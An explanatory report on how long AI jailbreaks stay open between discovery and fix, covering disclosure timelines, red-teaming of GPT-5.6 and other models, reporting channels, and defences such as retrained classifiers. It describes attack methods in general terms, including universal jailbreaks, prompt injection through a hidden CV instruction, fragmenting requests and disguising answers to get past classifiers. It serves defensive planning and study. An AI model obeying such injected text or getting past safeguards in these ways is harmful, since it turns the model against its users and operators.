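# The gap between the discovery of an AI jailbreak and its fix, and how organisations can plan for it

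## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the dates that mark the gap

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes it do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A model that refuses to write malware may write it for a user who disguises the request or works up to it over a long conversation. The developer is the company that trains the model and maintains its safeguards. It finds some jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which people or programs working for the system's defenders attack it, and learns of others from outside researchers or real attacks. It then changes something so that the technique fails, or at least fails more often. A deploying organisation, a company or public body that has built the model into its product or work, stays exposed until that change reaches its system and works there. The gap starts when anyone first discovers the jailbreak and ends when the deploying organisation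 has confirmed a working fix in its own system.

New jailbreak techniques will keep appearing, and each opens its own gap between discovery and fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a particular jailbreak becomes less effective as developers update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness persists.

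### What stands between a prompt and an answer

A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company reselling it, and the organisation using it holds no copy. The organisation's software sends a request over the internet and receives an answer. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides the request into three parts: a system prompt, which sets the model's job and rules; the user's message; and data, such as retrieved documents, web pages or the output of software tools.

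A retailer might run its customer-service agent on a hosted model. The agent reads customers' orders and issues refunds. Its system prompt contains the refund policy, the user's message is the complaint, and the data is the order record, including anything the customer typed into the delivery notes.

Safeguards are all the measures against misuse, and Anthropic lists four layers of them. Safety training teaches the model to refuse. Its effects are stored in the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so changing them requires a new version of the weights, called a model update. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They run alongside the model, so the developer can retrain one without changing the model. A change like this, made outside the model, is called an interim fix. Access controls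 determine who may use a capability. Offline monitoring searches past traffic for patterns of misuse. It can reveal a jailbreak, but only after the model has answered.

Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests (false refusals) and sometimes miss dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts more false refusals to miss fewer dangerous requests, so it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a request into this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

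Breadth describes what an attacker gets out of the model, which may differ from what a given organisation loses. Kumari writes in *Explained* that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone. A narrow technique that only makes the agent less strict about refunds could cost the retailer more than a universal one that extracts malware. The developer may also have no plan to fix the problems that matter to the retailer. Anthropic places fraud outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. It also says it does not intend to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt.

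Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the person typing may well be the victim rather than the attacker. Instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, turn it against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

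Damianakis and Psounis also count a user's own message as an injection, a direct one, if it overrides the application's instructions, and they keep "jailbreak" for attacks on the model's safety training. This report instead distinguishes the two by how the attacker's text reaches the model. A customer who talks the retailer's agent past a safeguard in the chat window has used a jailbreak, while someone who plants text in a web page that the agent later reads has used an injection. An attack can combine the two, with an injection bringing in the attacker's text and a jailbreak inside that text getting the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

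Blocking one technique is much easier for a developer than closing the route by which hostile text arrives. Programmers defeat an older attack, SQL injection, by having the database software keep commands apart from data. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. A fix for one technique leaves the route open, so the dates below track only the handling of that technique, whichever way it arrived.

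### From discovery to the organisation's own test

Software security has a settled vocabulary for this. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, names six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A jailbreak in a hosted model needs finer divisions towards the end:

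1. Someone finds the technique.
2. The finder reports it to the developer.
3. The developer confirms that it works.
4. The developer blocks it with an interim fix.
5. The developer addresses it in a model update.
6. A fix reaches the version that the organisation runs.
7. The organisation's own test confirms that the fix works.

Remediation has two dates because a retrained classifier and a new set of weights are different kinds of fix and arrive at different times. Deployment also has two, because a fix's arrival does not show that it works. CERT/CC likewise treats "fix ready" and "fix deployed" as separate states, and gives each deploying organisation its own deployment state.

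Some of these dates may never come, because a finder may tell nobody or a developer may decline to act on a report. Gleave, drawing on experience of testing models before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

Publication has no fixed place in the list, though for software it usually follows the fix. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined a sample of flaws and found that the fix came before disclosure in about 86% of cases and after it in about 6%. This is largely due to a convention that the finder keeps quiet for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, while the maintainer prepares a fix. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the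 convention assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They also describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of silence ended.

Attackers may also be the first to find a flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study of 18 software flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The danger can therefore rise sharply within a gap when a flaw is published.

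An invented timeline for a retailer shows how the dates fit together. The retailer buys its model through a cloud company and uses a pinned version. This is a fixed, dated version that a customer keeps until it chooses to switch.

| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher finds the technique | 0 |
| 9 March | The researcher reports it | 7 |
| 13 March | The developer confirms it | 11 |
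| 20 March | The developer installs a retrained classifier on its own platform; the cloud company does not yet have it | 18 |
| 6 April | The researcher publishes | 35 |
| 18 May | The developer releases a model update that resists the technique | 77 |
| 8 June | The retailer switches from its pinned version to the updated one | 98 |
| 11 June | The retailer's own test confirms the fix | 101 |

The gap in this case is 101 days, from the discovery of the jailbreak to the retailer's own test. Three people could each measure "the lag" over a different interval and correctly get a shorter figure. The developer counts 18 days from discovery to the interim fix. A researcher who wants the model itself to resist counts 77 days from discovery to the model update. The retailer's head of security counts 63 days from publication, when the threat became common knowledge, to the day protection reached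 the retailer. If the retailer had bought from the developer directly and confirmed the new classifier on 23 March, its gap for the same jailbreak would have been 21 days.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy keep such intervals separate in their work on software, because figures cannot be compared if their starting point changes without notice. They also found that the dates are seldom available. Of 3,758 software flaws with evidence of exploitation, only 15.7% had any dated evidence of a patch, and none had the date the vendor received a report. The date an organisation installs a fix is private to it. A deploying organisation that wants to know its own gap must record the last two dates itself.

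The starting date is the least certain, because a recorded discovery shows only that someone knew of the technique by then. If the retailer's developer later searches its logs and finds an attacker using the technique on 16 February, the gap becomes 115 days, even though the fix date is the same. Any gap that starts from a researcher's report is best read as a minimum.

### How the software patch gap compares

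Software has long had a similar gap. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use "patch gap" for the period when a flaw is public but only some devices have the patch. The patch itself helps attackers, who compare the old and new code to see what the vendor repaired. In tests at Anthropic, the researchers gave models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code. Fixes appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before their release to users. Claude Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour, and eight in roughly 12 hours. The exploits ran against that component outside the full browser, and a real campaign would need further steps.

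Public records do not yet show attackers moving at that speed. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record. The median time from record to listing stayed between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA has still shortened its deadlines. Its June 2026 directive gives federal civilian agencies three days to fix the worst cases. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, describes these as exposed, already exploited flaws that attackers can exploit automatically to gain full control.

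Jailbreaks pose the same basic danger as software flaws, since attackers can exploit both until protection is in place. A retrained classifier on a developer's server reveals less than a software patch because outsiders don't get the old and new versions to compare, though they can still send prompts and see which ones fail.

The fixes themselves differ more. A correct software patch removes the flaw and permanently stops the attack that used it, although Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. A jailbreak fix lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, but seldom brings it to zero. Anthropic reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly refused more routine coding requests. It said that what still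 got through was too limited to help an attacker. If a different technique still succeeded in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, an attacker who tried it a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Confirming a fix therefore means measuring the success rate against a limit chosen beforehand. The organisation then has to save those tests and repeat them after every change, a practice called regression testing, because a later change to the model or its classifiers can bring the old fault back.

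Fixes are easier to deliver to a hosted model than to ordinary software. Every owner of ordinary software has to install the patch, and large organisations can be slow to do so. Lbath and colleagues note that over half a year may pass before 90% of an enterprise's computers have a given fix for client software. The developer of a hosted model can change its own servers once and protect everyone whose requests pass through them, without customers having to do anything. That advantage shrinks when requests pass through another company's servers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with its new classifier, it gave 1 July 2026 as the date for its own platform but promised customers of three cloud services access "as quickly as possible". The advantage also shrinks when customers pin a model version. The developer may be able to put a new classifier in front of the old weights, but a model update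 doesn't protect anyone who has stayed on the previous version.

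## How developers' testing and release schedules leave jailbreaks open

Developers look for jailbreaks before they release a model. Some stay open because developers stop searching at the release date, before they have found every jailbreak, and because they keep changing safeguards after testers have examined them.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows how this happens. OpenAI made this family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, broadly available in July 2026. It described the safety tests in a system card, a document that developers publish alongside a new model. The card is OpenAI's own account, even where it reports what outside testers found.

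### The search inside the company

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks and worried less about those that work for a single task. The company reasoned that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would need far more effort and get worse results. Focusing limited testing time on the worst harms is reasonable, but it knowingly leaves narrow jailbreaks open. A jailbreak that only makes the retailer's agent careless about refunds would be a low priority in such testing, and testers might not look for it at all.

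OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running a single Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. Some searches refined an attack step by step, while others learned by trial and error which attacks succeed. The company then tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether the jailbroken model could still do difficult work. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI used this result to strengthen the safeguards, and the same attack then succeeded on none.

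The 0% result is good evidence that the repair worked against that one attack, which OpenAI already had, but weak evidence about techniques the programs never tried. GPU hours measure how hard the company looked, but they can't show what share of possible jailbreaks it found, because nobody knows how many exist. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to discover. Attackers can automate their searches too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

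An attacker can also start from content the classifiers already miss. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, many of them borderline. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. Ordinary traffic is easier to judge, so these figures don't measure the miss rate in everyday use.

### What outside testers found

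Four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before OpenAI published the card. Their special connection showed the classifiers' verdicts in real time and the safety monitor's written reasoning, neither of which a real attacker would see. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards separately, in rounds. It had worked this way with OpenAI since May 2025, when it began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two earlier products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two organisations met about once a week until the products came out that summer.

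Those rounds produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers. Several flaws were in the product's configuration and let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

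For the test of GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious cybersecurity requests. In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every request. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a Digital Watch news report on the institute's own account, describes the same finding.

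OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns, but it offers no independent confirmation that the institute's jailbreak was fixed.

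For GPT-5.6, the institute could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the live classifier verdicts. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and they didn't appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't report the number of rounds or separate results for each, so readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks were becoming harder to find.

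OpenAI says it mitigated all of the private testers' findings, but it says only that, by launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. The institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

The time these tests took doesn't predict how long a criminal would need. The institute's experts worked faster because they could see information that outsiders can't and, in the 2025 rounds, because OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. But criminals have no deadline, and many of them can try at once.

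Time to a jailbreak also varies with the type of harm. Davies (2025), of UK AISI, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He said every system tested had eventually failed, but for some models the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. He credited the developers' engineering work, since more capable models were barely more resistant than weaker ones. An organisation deploying a model and worried about fraud or abusive content should probably expect a time nearer ten minutes, because developers have put most of their effort into other harms.

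### What changes between the test and the product

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 while it was still testing the model's safeguards, according to the preview edition of the system card, so some people were using the model before testing had finished.

OpenAI changed the model again after the full release, putting a newer version of Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August. Its coding tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, lists the same safeguards for both versions. However, some of them are classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activity while it writes an answer, and OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ between models. An outside test of the July version is therefore only indirect evidence about the August one.

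A new model can be slightly weaker than its predecessor in one layer of defence. In tests of the models' own refusals, without classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also accepted more harmless biology requests, 98.9% against 91.7%. OpenAI may also loosen the classifiers. It says it launched with cautious cyber safeguards and will keep reducing their effect on legitimate users. Developers need to repeat their regression tests after each such change.

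A jailbreak that still works becomes more useful as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If a technique carries over from one model to the next and reduces capability as little as the one OpenAI tried on CyberGym, its user gets a much more capable assistant for no extra work.

OpenAI did rerun old attacks on its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions in tests of earlier jailbreaks. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark. However, new searches found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against adapted attacks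 when it published the card.

Four private organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's account of its jailbreak testing includes no round with UK AISI, whose experts had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards every time, so it is hard to know how much of the result comes from better safeguards and how much from different testers. The amount of computing used doesn't help answer this, because OpenAI's figure of 200,000 GPU hours can't be compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The newer figure covers one part of the automated search and excludes the computing used by the attacking programs, which had also become more efficient.

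Even without classifiers, Astra seems much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference in everyday use, because OpenAI designed the prompts to break earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

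### Bounties and monitoring after launch

Once a model is public, developers can pay outsiders to keep looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions without triggering moderation. Participants needed an invitation or a successful application. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that the offer covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, with testing from 28 April to 27 July 2026.

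OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and extended the bounty programme to GPT-5.6. After 27 July, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope. An organisation that had pinned GPT-5.5 would get no further protection from the programme, although attackers could keep trying to jailbreak that model.

OpenAI also runs its automated red-teaming continuously after launch and has a rapid response team for new reports. It monitors for accounts whose requests repeatedly come close to dangerous subjects, and it can restrict or ban them. A deploying organisation may serve thousands of customers through a single account. OpenAI lets it attach an identifier to each customer's traffic, so that OpenAI can penalise one abusive customer without cutting off the whole application.

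Attacks on the finished product can uncover problems that earlier testing missed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body with early access to ChatGPT Agent, found two security flaws in it after its release. CAISI's attack, which combined these flaws with a way to hijack the agent, worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI could directly contact the people who could repair the product, which few outside researchers can do.

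### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, head of the non-profit testing organisation FAR.AI, reviewed the reporting routes. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for jailbreaks. Most routes came with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from discussing the work.

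| Developer | Jailbreaks covered | Who can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted participants | NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted participants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity, for Fable 5 | Anyone | No NDA and no payment; finder agrees publication date with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
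| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its disclosure programme | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bounty programme | Anyone, by email | No clear process |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | No dedicated route | None |

The programmes that exclude jailbreaks do accept conventional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Google's feedback buttons let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Reports sent to SpaceXAI's email address may not reach anyone. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

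None of the routes in the table covers the retailer's refund problem, so the retailer would have to raise it with the developer as an ordinary customer.

Developers that accept reports also decide how serious they are, often by criteria they keep private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that one developer may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another would barely notice. They also see a conflict of interest, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic and several partners have published a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but the other programmes have no equivalent yet.

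### The dispute over secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak quiet, because one that helps people make biological or chemical weapons could do serious harm even if it were exposed only briefly. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this, but they object that the confidentiality agreements last indefinitely and cover jailbreaks that no longer work, which protects the developer's reputation more than the public.

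The contracts also make it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If the finder stays silent to be safe, the second developer's customers remain exposed to a technique that the first developer has already blocked.

Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument applies better to the underlying weakness than to individual techniques. OpenAI worked on mitigations for the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6 before launch, even though the institute expected to find similar ones.

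Fear of lawsuits may also lead developers to leave reports unacknowledged. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present this fear as a possible explanation, but they have no direct evidence for it in any particular case.

They also doubt that the severity of the harm determines how open a channel is, and suspect that outside pressure explains it better. Anthropic created its open cyber channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, while its programme for weapons of mass destruction stayed closed. The difference may instead arise because details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to circulate. That would justify tight rules before a fix, but it's a weaker argument for permanently banning discussion of the finding in general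 terms.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from easier reporting. Barton-Cooper has had findings ignored, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. But they quote the contract terms behind their main complaints, and OpenAI's description of its bounty confirms that its NDA covers everything a participant finds.

The immediate proposals would leave developers in charge. An NDA would still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but the finder could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their severity criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Reporting programmes would run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Developers would also routinely share jailbreak data under an existing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry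 body.

In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would vet people who submit reports, grade each jailbreak on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone involved would keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited period while the developers prepared fixes. The clearinghouse would then help the finder publish and pay a reward from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how long each model's fixes took, which organisations deploying the models can't find out today. The main danger is that its large collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves.

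In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Someone who finds a flaw can use it even when the developer has no reporting form. The project is at an early stage, and it can't compel a developer to respond. *From bugs to bypasses*, published by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, also examined how to adapt software disclosure practices to AI safeguards.

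### Why some finders publish and others stay silent

A finder who wants to report a jailbreak responsibly may have to either sign an indefinite NDA or go without a confidential channel. Many finders instead post their jailbreaks on the social network X. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that some want attention, some want to retaliate against a developer that treated them badly, and others hope publicity will force a quick fix.

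Other researchers say nothing because they fear the consequences. Trying to get forbidden answers breaches the developers' usage policies, and the legal protections that companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Some capable people may avoid the official programmes. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants whose submissions OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to stay silent.

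Money can also give finders a reason not to report a jailbreak. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. OpenAI's $50,000 reward may persuade some people to report, but it is open only to those OpenAI accepts into the programme. It also covers only universal biological jailbreaks, though OpenAI may choose to pay for a partial success. Buyers who intend to use a jailbreak, and criminals and armed groups that discover their own, want it to stay secret because a report would prompt the developer to block it. According to reports cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

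## How a jailbreak is fixed and how long each kind of fix takes

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by suspending accounts, blocking a known pattern or retraining a safety classifier, none of which changes the model itself. It can also change the model's weights, through further safety training or by releasing a new model. Changes outside the model can take effect within hours or days, while new weights take longer to train and test. The quickest fixes tend to stop the fewest variants of a jailbreak.

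### Suspending accounts

Suspending an account removes one user, but the technique still works for everyone else who knows it. The banned user can also try the same prompt from a new account. The model and its classifiers stay the same, so the developer only has to check its judgement that the user was abusing the service. But if the account belongs to the retailer, a mistaken ban cuts off every customer who uses its agent.

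A developer can cut off access almost at once. In June 2026 a US government order, effective immediately, required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Detecting misuse takes longer. Offline monitoring searches past traffic, so a suspension usually comes after at least one jailbreak has succeeded.

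### Blocking a known pattern

A developer with an example of an attack can build a filter that rejects similar requests. The filter can use a search pattern to find telltale wording or layout, or compare each request with a store of past attacks. Before switching it on, the developer has to check that it catches the known examples and lets ordinary requests through. A program can do both checks in one run against saved prompts.

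*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that updates such a store automatically. It searches for newly published collections of jailbreaks, uses their popularity as a rough guide to quality, and adds them on a schedule that its operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. On a monthly schedule, a newly published technique could go unblocked for about a month, or longer if the collection containing it takes time to become popular.

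Filters of this kind recognise attacks by their resemblance to earlier ones. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that an attack in a truly new form matches none of the accumulated rules. They add that a store of known attacks can't contain one that nobody has encountered yet, and that stored examples are of limited help in recognising variants.

### The Rapid Response experiment

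The idea of fixing a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed watching for new jailbreaks and adapting quickly once one appeared. Most earlier research had tried to build defences that would withstand every attack from the start.

Their benchmark used six known techniques, including automatic rewording, long conversations that lead up to a forbidden request, and coded text. For each technique, the researchers prepared one set of attacks for the defence to learn from and two to test it. One test set applied the same technique to different forbidden requests. The other used an altered version of the technique, such as a different code, to imitate an attacker adapting to the defence. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

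One example is too little to train a classifier on, so the researchers used a language model to generate more. The model summarised the strategy behind the example, then wrote imitations aimed at other forbidden requests, 1,000 for each technique. The researchers compared five defences that learned from these imitations. The most successful was fine-tuning, which trained the existing classifier further on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

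With one example of each technique, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same techniques and more than 15 on the altered versions. Much of the gain came from the imitations. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations. Search patterns written by a language model also cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed.

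All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, though the increase was minimal for the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a public collection of questions that people had put to ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the test probably favoured the retrained classifier, because its retraining used WildChat prompts and the original classifier had most likely never seen any. The retailer's customers write about parcels and refunds, so the retailer could see a higher rate of false refusals.

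The experiment measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes to build. It shows that a developer can make a useful fix with very little information, as long as somebody notices the attack and passes on an example. The researchers also wrote the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can see which attempts fail and keep changing them. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence learns may design techniques to get around it. They think rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because some attacks will succeed before the fix. The retailer can absorb a few bad refunds, but even one answer that helps someone build a weapon may do too much harm.

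### Retraining a classifier in a live product

Ming and colleagues report timings, which the earlier experiment did not. Several of them work at or with Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safety classifier, and they produced the figures themselves. When Sangfor's staff confirm that a new kind of attack has got past the classifier, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations. About half are harmless requests, some in the same unusual style as the attack, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the style as dangerous.

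Staff spend about two hours confirming and describing the threat. Writing the conversations takes five hours, checking them three and training six, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed an extra stage of training and took 24 hours. Sangfor took 40 to 90 hours per threat to do the same work by hand.

Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The F1 score falls both when a classifier misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests. If two attempts fail, people take over.

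Retraining can reduce false refusals as well as missed attacks. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests disguised as role-play, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. The classifier also kept its general ability, scoring higher after six rounds than at the start on five of six public benchmarks and 0.24 points lower on the sixth.

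Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models writing the training data were weak in that language. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn to stop a jailbreak that develops over a long conversation.

The 16 hours begin when staff start confirming the threat, so they exclude the time taken to notice it. Ming and colleagues also say that release review now partly determines how quickly a fix is released. Their classifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a developer guarding against more dangerous uses may need to do much more checking.

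Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a slower update that took "several weeks". The company rewrote the rules that define dangerous content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Anthropic wanted to reduce false refusals, so the update was less urgent than a fix for a jailbreak in circulation. By comparison, the company built its classifier for the jailbreak technique reported in Fable 5 in under three weeks.

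Faster retraining helps only the customers who receive the new classifier. In the retailer's timeline, cutting the developer's work from seven days to one would not have helped the retailer until its cloud company had the new version.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that developers can use the rules to generate large amounts of training data, and can revise the rules when a new threat appears. The original system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.

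In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, found two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could break a forbidden request into harmless-looking fragments, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. They responded with a classifier that reads the request and answer together.

This kind of disguise often makes the model less useful to an attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that preserved more of the model's ability.

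Reading both sides of the conversation made the classifier stronger but about 50% more expensive to run. Later versions cut the cost by screening all traffic with a cheaper check and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

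Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Extra computing (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
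|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

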